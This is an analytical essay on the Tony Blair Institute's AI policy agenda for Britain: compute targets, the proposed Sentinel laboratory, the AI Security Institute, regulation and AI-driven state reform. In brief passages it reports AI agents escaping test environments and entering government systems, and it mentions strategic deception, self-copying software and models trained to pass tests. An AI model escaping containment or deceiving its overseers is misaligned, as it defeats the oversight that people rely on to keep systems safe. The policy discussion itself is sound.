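# The Tony Blair Institute's AI policy agenda for Britain and the reform of the state

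## The institute and its 2023 report on AI

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit body that publishes policy papers and advises governments. Tony Blair, Labour prime minister of Britain from 1997 to 2007, founded it in 2016. Since early 2023 its staff have argued that Britain should put artificial intelligence (AI) at the centre of national strategy and rebuild government around it. The argument began with two papers that Blair issued jointly with William Hague, the Conservative leader he beat at the 2001 general election, who later became foreign secretary. They wanted a programme that could survive a change of government, and they used their cross-party partnership to promote it. In *S&T*, a newsletter post about the first paper, James Phillips asked foreign readers to imagine Barack Obama and Mitt Romney issuing a joint report.

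The first paper, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), came out in February 2023 and covered biotechnology and climate technology as well as AI. Its central idea is the "strategic state", a government that uses data and technology to make public services cheaper and better, and that organises itself around science from the prime minister down. Blair and Hague expected such a state to end up smaller than today's, though they insisted that size was not what mattered.

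They saw the Treasury as the main obstacle. They accused it of "policymaking by accountant", saying that its officials judged risky research by tests suited to roads and hospitals and that it had no dedicated science staff. They proposed budgets of seven to ten years for research bodies, review by experts instead of value-for-money audits, and a science unit spanning Number 10 (the prime minister's office) and the Cabinet Office. Their model was the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines under exemptions from normal rules. On AI, they wanted the government to buy general-purpose systems from a consortium of domestic firms and to start a public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, so that Britain would not depend entirely on outside suppliers. They also called for a digital identity for every resident. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague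 call for a remade strategic state* pointed out that this was likely to revive the controversy over Blair's attempt to introduce identity cards.

By June, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and ministers had begun to spend on AI. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release of 24 April, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, a unit to work on the most capable general-purpose models. The £100 million came on top of about £900 million for computing power ("compute"). The larger sum was to pay for an exascale supercomputer, which performs at least a billion billion calculations a second, and an AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers.

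Both projects came from an expert panel under Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice-president. In the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), the panel counted fewer than 1,000 top-grade accelerators available to British researchers. Accelerators are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), suited to the calculations AI needs. The panel recommended at least 3,000 more, and an exascale machine by 2026. In February Blair and Hague had urged ministers to carry out the panel's recommendations in full as soon as they appeared, but four months later TBI considered them far too small.

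### Advice and the machinery of government

The second joint paper, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and two colleagues, 2023), came out on 13 June 2023 with the same main title as the first and AI in its subtitle. Blair and Hague signed the foreword. Nearly all of the paper's more than fifty recommendations rest on the diagnosis that AI was moving fast and that its direction was hard to predict, because progress came more from tinkering than from theory. Even developers did not know everything their systems could do. The people who understood the technology worked in a few private laboratories and "definitely not in the Whitehall system". The diagnosis also held that Britain's standing depended too heavily on DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London.

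Their sharpest criticism was that official advisers had not noticed the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern chatbots) or large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. They pointed out that the latest AI strategies of the government, Cambridge University and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, contained little or nothing on the subject. In September, Jean Innes, the Turing's incoming chief executive, told a House of Lords inquiry that such models had been current among researchers for some time (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She was surely right, but the criticism still stands because it was about what reached ministers. The compute review does mention a Turing plan to build a large language model, but it came out in March 2023, after ChatGPT.

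The report's proposals started with a joint team from Number 10 and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI. The team would give the prime minister direct access to technical advisers. Ministers would dissolve the AI Council, their outside expert committee, and give priority to "meaningful input from leading global tech companies". *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a blog post by someone who worked on the report, gives a slightly different account, in which a new group of technical experts would replace the Council and provide input to the taskforce. The difference matters because technical experts need not work for technology companies.

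Macon-Cooney and colleagues praised ministers for creating the taskforce and wanted its chair to report to the prime minister. The government had said in April that the taskforce would report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the proposal amounted to removing the technology secretary from the reporting line.

The bigger proposed change was to the taskforce's funding. The Treasury normally asks for a business case, which sets out in advance what a project will deliver, and no one can write an honest one for research whose results are unknown. Macon-Cooney and colleagues therefore wanted the taskforce to be exempt from that process and free to hire its own people. They also wanted it to have more than £100 million, which was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget. It would begin by looking for problems worth solving and choose a mission later, with the prime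 minister's approval. This weakens the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce, as they partly admitted, because that taskforce knew from the start what it had to buy, and anyone could count the doses. A unit with no fixed mission and no business case is much harder to hold to account, and the prime minister's approval is only a slight check on it.

### Compute

The paper's most specific proposals are on compute. Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked for 30,000 accelerators instead of 3,000, with regular reviews of the number, and for exascale capacity within a year instead of by 2026. Suppliers had told the compute panel that an exascale system takes around 18 months to build once the contract is signed. Only rented machines could have met the one-year deadline, and the four authors allowed for renting.

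Macon-Cooney and colleagues used GPT-4 as their yardstick, putting 3,000 accelerators at ten per cent of what OpenAI had used to train it. They wrote that the exascale machine would let the entire British state train roughly one model of GPT-4's size, four years after OpenAI had done so. This second comparison is loose, because training a model takes a total number of calculations, and how many models a supercomputer can train depends on how long it runs. A machine at exactly one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) does about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in a year without interruption, and they did not say how much of the year they had in mind. The type of calculation matters too. AI training can use less precise arithmetic, so the UK Government's compute review credits Leonardo, an Italian machine well short of exascale on the usual measure, with ten exaflops of "AI performance".

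The stronger part of the argument is about growth. By the paper's figures, the compute behind leading models was doubling about every six months. At that rate it would grow 256-fold in four years, so a machine that could only just match GPT-4 in 2026 would be far behind that year's leading models. Macon-Cooney and colleagues doubted that the pace would fully hold. If it did, it would also weaken the case for their own remedy, because ten times as many accelerators would match only a little over three doublings, or about twenty months of growth.

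The two groups arrived at such different figures for Britain in the same year, 3,000 and 30,000 accelerators, because they had different users in mind. The compute panel compared Britain with academic projects abroad, such as BLOOM, a language model that French researchers trained on 384 accelerators over four months. By that standard 3,000 was generous. The figure of 30,000 follows only if the state ought to be able to work on the scale of a leading company, which is the claim in dispute.

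Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who spoke at the launch and whom the paper thanks, agreed with TBI. He noted in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* that some corporate laboratories already had ten times the planned 3,000 chips, and that the AI company Anthropic had suggested the United States spend $4 billion on a cluster of 100,000. At that price per chip, 30,000 would cost $1.2 billion, or roughly the whole £900 million that ministers had set aside for both projects. Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave no price, but they said Britain needed new money on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, and that ministers should find it by cutting other large commitments. Hague, quoted in Verdict, wondered whether spending £100 billion on a railway and £1 billion on a supercomputer would look right in a few years.

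More compute would come with conditions. Researchers who wanted larger amounts from the AI Research Resource would have to undergo outside scrutiny and show that they would use the compute responsibly. This "tiered access" idea came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that had criticised the compute review for neglecting such controls. Companies renting out very large amounts of compute would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. Laboratories would report training runs above a threshold, perhaps the amount used for GPT-4, though Macon-Cooney and colleagues left open whether the law should require this or ministers should encourage it.

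### Sentinel

For the most capable systems they proposed a new national laboratory, under the placeholder name Sentinel, with three objectives:

- Its scientists would develop ways to test, interpret and contain advanced AI, and work out rules as they went. They would keep some of the tests secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.
- They would stay close enough to the frontier to advise Britain and its partners. They might, for instance, judge whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years, and help coordinate a slowdown. They would not push capabilities forward themselves unless safety improved too.
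- They would support alternatives to large language models, especially algorithms that people can interpret and control, since companies were concentrating on whatever sold best.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues also set four "red lines", conditions they expected the laboratory to fail without. It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and they cited DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year. It needed the legal freedoms of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the state's funder of high-risk research. A technical expert had to lead it, possibly the head of a company's frontier laboratory. It also needed strong information security to contain dangerous models and keep them from leaking. They would rather the government funded nothing than a laboratory too small to matter internationally.

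The report's case for joining a laboratory to a regulator rests on its slogan that "regulation is research; research is regulation". Nobody had laws for AI models comparable to the known physics that a boiler inspector can work from, and users kept finding new abilities in models already on sale. A regulator with a fixed list of tests would therefore soon be testing for the wrong things. This seems to me the most original idea in the report, and it does not depend on any particular forecast about superintelligence.

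The international comparisons are weaker. Macon-Cooney and colleagues loosely compared Sentinel to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states fund together, and hoped that within five years it would do for AI what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. But the agency's inspectors work under agreements that oblige states to let them in. Sentinel would have started with whatever code and model details companies pledged to hand over. Disclosure would have become a legal duty only if other countries agreed. Britain was to launch Sentinel alone and invite allies to join.

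To make room, the government would wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work and redirect the money, leaving the Turing to focus on digital twins (computer models of physical systems). Macon-Cooney and colleagues argued that the Turing had failed to keep Britain at the forefront of AI. They thought lack of money only partly explained this, since Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, had done first-rate work on a small budget.

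Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, told Times Higher Education that these comments were "ill-informed" and that TBI had not sought a wide range of opinion. The paper's acknowledgements partly support him. Of the eighteen people listed, eight came from companies or an investment firm, including three from DeepMind. The others included AI policy researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but nobody was listed as affiliated with the Turing or a university computer science department. Smith's defence of the Turing was less convincing. The complaint was about frontier research, but he cited the institute's partnerships and its ability to bring experts together, then asked for significant new investment. UKRI's later *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found scientific excellence there but also a need for clearer focus and stronger governance,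 while UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported a call for a complete overhaul.

### Regulation and possible bans

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to have fairly light rules and a technically skilled regulator. They proposed that it diverge from the European Union, whose AI Act was then a draft, but let companies have their models assessed voluntarily against EU standards so that they could export. Britain would broadly follow American standards at first, and set up its own regulator alongside Sentinel in the medium term.

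They wanted much stricter rules internationally. They proposed a United Nations framework confined to the most urgent dangers, talks that included China, and a discussion of which capabilities governments might have to ban everywhere. They distinguished AI that helps a person from agents, which act on their own, and wrote that agents "may ultimately prove too dangerous" to develop in highly capable forms. Their other candidates for a ban were strategic deception, the impersonation of specific people without permission, software that copies itself autonomously, and the use of AI to make biological weapons or launch nuclear ones. Such bans can be compatible with light regulation in Britain, because they would cover only a few capabilities and would work only if every country applied them. The paper doesn't include a test for when an agent has become too capable, which would presumably be Sentinel's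 job to develop.

Some researchers disliked the direction of the debate. A week before the paper came out, Lawrence (2023), a Cambridge professor of machine learning and a member of the AI Council, wrote to the technology secretary to support her plan to rely on existing regulators. He warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". At the launch, Benaich also argued that nobody had shown how current systems could lead to one that would try to destroy the world. He added that large companies had their own reasons to favour government licences for models, which would burden their open-source competitors.

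This criticism applies to the paper less than it might seem. Macon-Cooney and colleagues listed existential risk as one of six kinds of risk, alongside bias, disinformation and unemployment, and did not propose a licence. On uncertainty, they reasonably replied that Covid-19 had shown how badly governments cope with events they have not prepared for. Where they proposed specific domestic rules, as on deepfakes, the problems were practical. They wanted companies to label synthetic media. In *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, an interview for the news site Sifted, Tim Smith (2023) asked Blair how that could work when anyone can edit out a watermark. Blair replied that he was not sure, but that rule-breakers should face strong sanctions.

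### Benefits without an application

The paper's main example of AI in public services is a benefit paid without anyone having to apply. In Austria, family payments start within days of a birth being registered. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to extend this approach, using a three-step process. Officials would first work out whom a service should reach, using data from across government to find people at risk of missing out. They would then establish who is eligible, and finally transfer the money automatically. AI would have its largest role in the second step, where it could weigh more circumstances than fixed rules do, estimate the probability that a person qualifies, and flag borderline cases for review.

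I think the Austrian example doesn't support everything the report bases on it. Once a birth is registered, the state can pay the family by linking records, without predicting anything. Using a model to estimate eligibility is different and riskier. Anyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money whatever the model's estimate, and an error means either a wrong payment or a family that goes without.

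Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted safeguards against bias and invented answers, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, and a database where people could report incidents. Blair was more relaxed about these risks. Tim Smith said to him that the government already used algorithms to choose whom to investigate for welfare fraud, often to the disadvantage of marginalised groups. Blair answered that "you've got to go with this because of the enormous benefits" and then look into the areas where bias might arise.

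Benaich had the more mundane worry that the health service had paper records and old computer systems, while AI needs a well-defined task and plenty of clean data. He recalled that DeepMind had dropped its original plan to use AI in the NHS and built a task-management app for clinicians instead.

### Technology companies as danger and as advisers

Macon-Cooney and colleagues argued for a stronger state because competition meant that safety was not the companies' priority, and because a company in control of advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. They concluded that government needed its own capability "to balance private-sector power". Yet they also wanted the same companies to advise government, with a bigger voice once the AI Council had gone. Company experts and executives would spend a year inside government on a "tour of duty", and senior officials would go to work in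 the companies.

There is a decent defence of this, because the companies had the knowledge and a state cannot build a counterweight without the people who have it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also saw the conflict of interest, and wrote that one purpose of public research was to give ministers "non-conflicting expertise". But recruiting from a company is very different from taking its advice. A scientist who leaves DeepMind to run Sentinel no longer works for DeepMind, while an executive on a one-year posting expects to go back. Their only specific safeguard for the postings was a code of conduct to limit regulatory capture (an industry bending its regulator to its own interests), which they immediately said must not be onerous. They did not ask for companies' advice to be public, or for companies to stay out of decisions on thresholds that would bind them. OpenAI was one of four organisations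 behind the text they quoted in support of customer checks.

Lawrence told the Communications and Digital Committee that September that he saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" by large technology companies keen to keep their systems closed. He also said the AI Council had worried, "when it existed", about questions such as the power software engineers hold over governments. Lawrence had sat on the Council and may have been biased in its favour. But if he was right, Macon-Cooney and colleagues had asked ministers to abolish a body that was already considering the imbalance they wanted to correct.

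The two halves of the plan also differ greatly in cost and speed. Ministers can close a committee and invite companies to advise within weeks, at almost no cost. A laboratory on DeepMind's scale would take years to build and cost about £1 billion a year. Phillips had said that the February paper's recommendations were interdependent and that ministers should adopt them as a package. The June paper does not make the companies' larger advisory role conditional on the opening of Sentinel, so a government could adopt only the cheaper half and become more dependent on the companies.

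## What happened to the 2023 proposals, and how the institute's position moved

Ministers adopted the cheaper proposals first, and by September 2023 the AI Council no longer existed. Governments later built some of the more expensive projects, but on a smaller scale than TBI wanted. This happened under the Conservative Rishi Sunak until July 2024, then under the Labour prime ministers Keir Starmer and, since July 2026, Andy Burnham. Several of the projects had begun before TBI's June 2023 paper, so a match between a proposal and an outcome doesn't show that the paper caused it.

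| Proposal in June 2023 | What governments did | When | Under way before the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce chair reports to the prime minister | Appointed a chair who reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary | June 2023 | Yes |
| Sentinel, a national AI laboratory | Set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Partly, as the taskforce |
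| 30,000 public accelerators | Installed about 6,500 in two main machines | By July 2025 | Yes, with a target of 3,000 |
| Exascale computing within a year | Chose Edinburgh, shelved the machine, then revived it | 2023 to 2025 | Yes, for 2026 |
| Dissolve the AI Council | Closed it | By September 2023 | Unclear |
| Wind down the Turing Institute's AI work | Kept the institute and pressed it to focus on defence | 2025 | No |
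| A regulator alongside Sentinel | Created none | – | No |

### From the taskforce to the AI Security Institute

Five days after the paper came out, Sunak's government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce. That November, after an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The OECD's national policy database entry, *AI Security Institute* (2026), describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

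AISI does much of what TBI wanted Sentinel to do. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists testing the most advanced systems. It also gives the prime minister the kind of warning that Sentinel's scientists were supposed to give. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. He had asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him.

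AISI's budget is much smaller than the one TBI had in mind. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the American equivalent's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. That implies about $80 million for AISI, well under a tenth of the £1 billion a year that Macon-Cooney and colleagues cited for DeepMind. AISI's record suggests that a laboratory can matter internationally on far less money than they thought, at least for testing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But testing other people's models is much cheaper than working at the frontier, so AISI's success is little evidence of whether a state laboratory could do frontier work on such a budget.

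The larger gap is that AISI has no power to make a company act on a serious danger it finds. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs stressed that AISI is not a regulator and that companies cooperate with it voluntarily. They said this guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also leaves open what happens if AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees. The committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

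Voluntary access can take a lot of work to keep. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks negotiating with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access" to unreleased models for AISI. The talks worked, and by the time of his statement AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the talks would not have been needed if AISI had a legal right to see the models.

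AISI relies on companies' goodwill, like the first stage of Sentinel. TBI expected more to follow, including an international role like that of the nuclear inspectors. AISI has influence abroad but no such authority. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of proposed international standards. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so a British-led body looks unlikely to inspect American laboratories.

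AISI has not gained Sentinel's legal independence either. Tech Monitor reported that in 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a bill to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, but the institute's website still describes it as a research organisation within DSIT. That description may be out of date, since Burnham reorganised Whitehall in July 2026. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government. Narayan, for instance, made his October statement from the Cabinet Office.

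One of Burnham's changes did bring AI closer to the prime minister, as TBI had wanted in 2023. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. The taskforce reports directly to Burnham, who has since decided to chair a cabinet committee on AI.

### Public computing power

The AI Research Resource began with two main machines. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel accelerators, and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 from Nvidia. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025. Together they have about 6,500 accelerators, more than twice what the 2023 compute panel recommended and a little over a fifth of what TBI wanted. In January 2026 ministers announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful.

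The shortfall was smaller than the chip count suggests. TBI's benchmark was GPT-4, which OpenAI is widely thought to have trained on Nvidia's A100. Each of Isambard's chips does roughly three times as many AI calculations a second as an A100, so Isambard alone matches about 16,000 A100s, more than half of TBI's figure. But at the six-month doubling time the 2023 paper cited, leading models' computing requirements would have grown sixteenfold in the two years before Isambard opened.

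The exascale machine has had a more erratic history. Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site in October 2023. In August 2024 Starmer's government shelved the £800 million project, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, saying that its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. In June 2025 it changed its mind and committed up to £750 million to a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Suppliers had quoted 18 months to build one, so even if the government had signed a contract that day, the machine would have opened at the end of 2026, whereas TBI had wanted the capacity by mid-2024.

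Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 for the government. Its 50 recommendations cover the foundations of AI (computing power, data, skills and regulation), its use in public services and business, and support for British AI companies. They include "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more easily, and a National Data Library to open public data to researchers. Ministers agreed to take all 50 forward.

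On public compute, Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 turned this into a target of 420 exaflops of AI performance, up from about 21. This is much more ambitious than anything ministers had planned in 2023, and it reflects TBI's point that a one-off purchase soon goes out of date. But a twentyfold rise in five years means doubling about every 14 months. Compute that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold over the same period. The target makes sense as a way to give researchers a decent supply, but it would not let the state keep up with leading companies unless their growth slowed a lot.

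Most of the new capacity would be private. When it launched the plan, the UK government announced £14 billion of investment by three companies, more than £12 billion of it from Vantage Data Centres. Sifted's *UK needs 'urgent' AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025) put the state's commitment to compute at £1 billion. A private data centre in Wales may help the economy and keep data in the country, but ministers can't direct its chips to safety research as they can with Isambard, and TBI's original case for public compute depended on that kind of control.

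### The Turing Institute and the missing law

No government wound down the Alan Turing Institute, but ministers came to share TBI's dissatisfaction with it. In July 2025 Kyle told its leaders to concentrate on defence and national security and suggested that future funding depended on reform. Jean Innes, its chief executive, announced her resignation that September.

Britain also has no general AI regulator. Kyle's bill did not become law, and by 2025 ministers were emphasising the role of existing regulators instead. When asked that July whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that these regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Parallel Parliament also shows Baroness Lloyd taking the same position in the Lords in October. This policy makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software,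 because the health regulator knows what can go wrong in hospitals. It works less well for a model that could help with a cyberattack before anyone has put it to a particular use.

Under Burnham, ministers have moved part of the way back. In September 2026 they declined to support a backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

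The nearest thing to a law on frontier models is the amendment ministers tabled on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presented it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly. On her account, if an essential service such as an energy company relied on an AI company's models, the government could inspect that AI company anywhere in the world, require tests of the models and punish refusals.

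Smith objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that friction could delay Britain's access to foreign models. She cited research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The figures are a reason to draft carefully, but they aren't decisive, because Britain had delays without a frontier law, and a late release is sometimes worth accepting if the model is dangerous. At the end of November the bill had still not passed, and the Commons committee concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

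### TBI's later papers

TBI's own views on regulation had changed by September 2024, when it published *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper on the bill that Labour was then planning. TBI now favoured sector-by-sector regulation for most AI, with a narrow law for frontier models and an independent safety institute. It wanted Parliament to leave thresholds, tests and rules on model access to expert authorities, which could revise them as the technology changed. This carried over the 2023 idea that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date.

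TBI broke with its earlier paper on who should hold power. In 2023 it had proposed that the regulator work beside Sentinel. Now it argued that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a company will show more to a tester that can't fine it. But some other body must then have the power to act on AISI's findings, and TBI's plan for delegated authorities only works once Parliament has created or empowered them. With AISI separate and no bill, Britain got only the testing half of the arrangement, which companies would find easier to accept than enforcement.

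TBI's position changed more on compute and model-building. In February 2023 Blair and Hague called for a public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. By July 2025, according to MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training* (2025), TBI thought that Britain should lead in using frontier models rather than compete with the United States, China and the Gulf states in training them. UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025) gave the figures behind this view, reporting that Britain held 3 per cent of the relevant computing power and the United States 75 per cent. TBI still wanted far more data centres, and faster planning and energy reform to get them built, because it feared that Britain would otherwise miss the economic benefits and depend on other countries.

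This was a reasonable response to two years of spending abroad that Britain couldn't match. It also gave up the ambition behind the 30,000 accelerators, which was for the state to work at the scale of a leading company. A country that runs foreign models in its own data centres is more secure than one that rents everything from overseas, but it still relies on foreign developers for the models.

TBI took up that difficulty in a January 2026 paper on sovereignty, which rejected self-sufficiency as a goal and treated sovereignty as the ability to make strategic choices while depending on others. Hardly any country could make its own advanced chips, run its own cloud services and train its own leading models, so a government has to decide which dependencies it can tolerate. The weakness of this approach is that a government needs bargaining power to have a choice. AISI may be Britain's best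 example of such power, since laboratories and the American government have reasons to want its expertise, but keeping even AISI's access took weeks of diplomacy.

Later in 2026 TBI called for a national laboratory for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and adapt. This would fit the sovereignty argument well, because no foreign supplier can switch off a model that Britain already holds. It differs sharply from Sentinel, which was meant to contain dangerous models and stop them from leaking. The Commons committee counted weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among its ten gaps, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. Whether the two aims conflict depends on how capable the laboratory's models would be. Less capable models for hospitals or councils would raise few of the worries that led TBI to propose Sentinel.

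From its 2023 safety agenda, TBI kept expert testing by the state and the case for a narrow law on frontier AI. It dropped the state laboratory on DeepMind's scale and the idea that a British institution would grow into the world's AI inspectorate. It also gave less prominence to possible bans on capabilities such as highly autonomous agents than it had in the June 2023 paper.

Public distrust had meanwhile become a central concern for TBI, chiefly as an obstacle to adoption. In 2025 TBI published a poll of more than 3,700 British adults, in which 38 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. Among people who had never used AI, 56 per cent considered it a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of weekly users. TBI took this as a reason to get more people using the technology. Using AI may well reassure people, but the poll can't establish that, because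 those who already distrust AI are less likely to try it.

Blair made his strongest case for speed in September 2026, when he told politicians that they could adapt to AI or suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage" (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*). He also warned governments not to give in to a growing public backlash against AI, because slower adoption could leave their countries poorer (Koopman, 2026, *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*). His own position had not moved far since his 2023 interview with Sifted.

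Two weeks earlier, however, Narayan had told the Commons that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own, the danger that had led TBI to consider a ban. The Commons committee shared Blair's aim of spreading AI through the economy, and cited estimates that it could add up to £38 billion a year to output. But it concluded that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments and entered government systems had damaged that trust. It saw binding safety rules as a way to get the growth that Blair feared a techlash would prevent. TBI's own poll is at least as consistent with the committee's argument as with Blair's.

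## The plan to rebuild government around AI, and the savings it promises

As TBI lost interest in a British rival to OpenAI, it wrote more about how the state should use other people's models. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) laid out the first full version of the plan in May 2024. TBI produced the paper with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients. Its starting point is a "doom loop" in public services. They depend heavily on staff, so they cost more as wages rise in the rest of the economy, even if each worker gets no more done. Governments respond by holding down pay and delaying investment, good people leave, and backlogs grow. The plan was for AI to break the loop by letting services do more without hiring more staff.

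An "AI Mission Control" in Number 10 would run the programme, under a chief executive who reported to the prime minister. Its first big job would be to link the government's data. Every department would have to give the others documented, secure access to its data, under a rule named after Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Departments would connect their old computer systems first and replace them gradually, which is quicker but leaves the new tools dependent on the old systems.

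With the data linked, each citizen would get a digital assistant to deal with the state on their behalf. Each official would have "AI co-workers" for drafting, research and routine casework. Ministers would have a "National Policy Twin", a computer model for testing policies before adopting them. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, to review its value-for-money tests so that departments could take more risks. Taking more risks is reasonable in a cheap pilot, but less so in a national programme promoted mainly for the money it would save.

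*Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (Large and Wain, 2026) turned these ideas into a general theory of public services, which TBI calls the "Reimagined State". It has three foundations. A universal digital ID would connect each person to their entitlements and let them control their data. Shared platforms, such as a national health platform developed from the NHS App, would replace separate systems for each service. A live data layer would show what was happening across all of them, so that staff could step in before a problem became a crisis.

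Ministers would then govern by "signal and steer". They would set thresholds, watch live data and intervene when a service crossed one, instead of issuing orders and sending inspectors afterwards. Funding would shift to whatever the data showed was working. Large and Wain credited Blair's own government with raising standards through targets, but their system shares the main weakness of targets, which is that staff have a reason to game a number once they know it triggers an intervention.

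In September 2026 TBI published *Leading in the Age of AI: How to Build an AI-Enabled State*, which gives the lead to the centre of government. As Koopman reported, TBI paired this overhaul with a call for a much bigger system of independent testing. Leading from the centre is difficult in Scotland, which runs its own health service, schools and councils. Number 10 can't order a Glasgow hospital to join a platform or share its records. TBI has said it does not seek more centralisation, and a central unit could confine itself to common technical standards. But "signal and steer" goes well beyond standards, because whoever sets the thresholds and moves the money has much of a manager's power. In Scotland, TBI's plan would need the agreement of Scottish ministers.

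### What Britain has adopted

Governments have taken up parts of the plan. Starmer's government brought Whitehall's digital teams together in 2024, but put them in DSIT instead of Number 10. Burnham's AI Taskforce, which has direct access to him, is closer to Mission Control. Civil servants have a set of AI tools called Humphrey. The government has also launched a GOV.UK app and worked on a chatbot for it, a modest start on the citizen's assistant. The National Policy Twin remains a proposal.

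Consult, one of the Humphrey tools, sorts public responses to government consultations. In 2025 ministers put the annual staff cost of this work at £20 million. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had said that AI could save £65 million a year on consultations. They may have counted other expenses, such as outside contractors, but the gap is wide for such a well-defined task. On the broader programme, *The Scaling State*, an October 2026 paper from the think tank Re:State, concluded that government had published digital strategies "like clockwork" but struggled to turn them into results.

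Digital ID got furthest before it was abandoned. Starmer announced a national scheme in September 2025, mainly to curb illegal working. According to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026), the projected cost was £1.8 billion over three years, and nearly three million people signed a petition against it. Burnham dropped the scheme in July 2026 and promised to put the money towards lower electricity bills, though it was unclear whether Starmer had ever fully funded it. Employers must still check that people have the right to work, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

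Burt (2026) reports in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that by September, certified private companies were close to becoming a mandatory part of identity checking, while the design of a government "wallet" for official documents was still in dispute. A private check can confirm someone's identity or age, but it doesn't connect their tax, benefit and health records, which was the purpose of the ID in Large and Wain's design. TBI's plan has lost the first of its three foundations, although officials can still match records using National Insurance and NHS numbers.

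TBI had expected digital ID to bring in £2 billion a year through less benefit fraud and better tax collection. If that was right, the scheme would have covered its three-year cost within about a year of being fully in operation. But critics were worried about surveillance, which an estimate of savings doesn't address.

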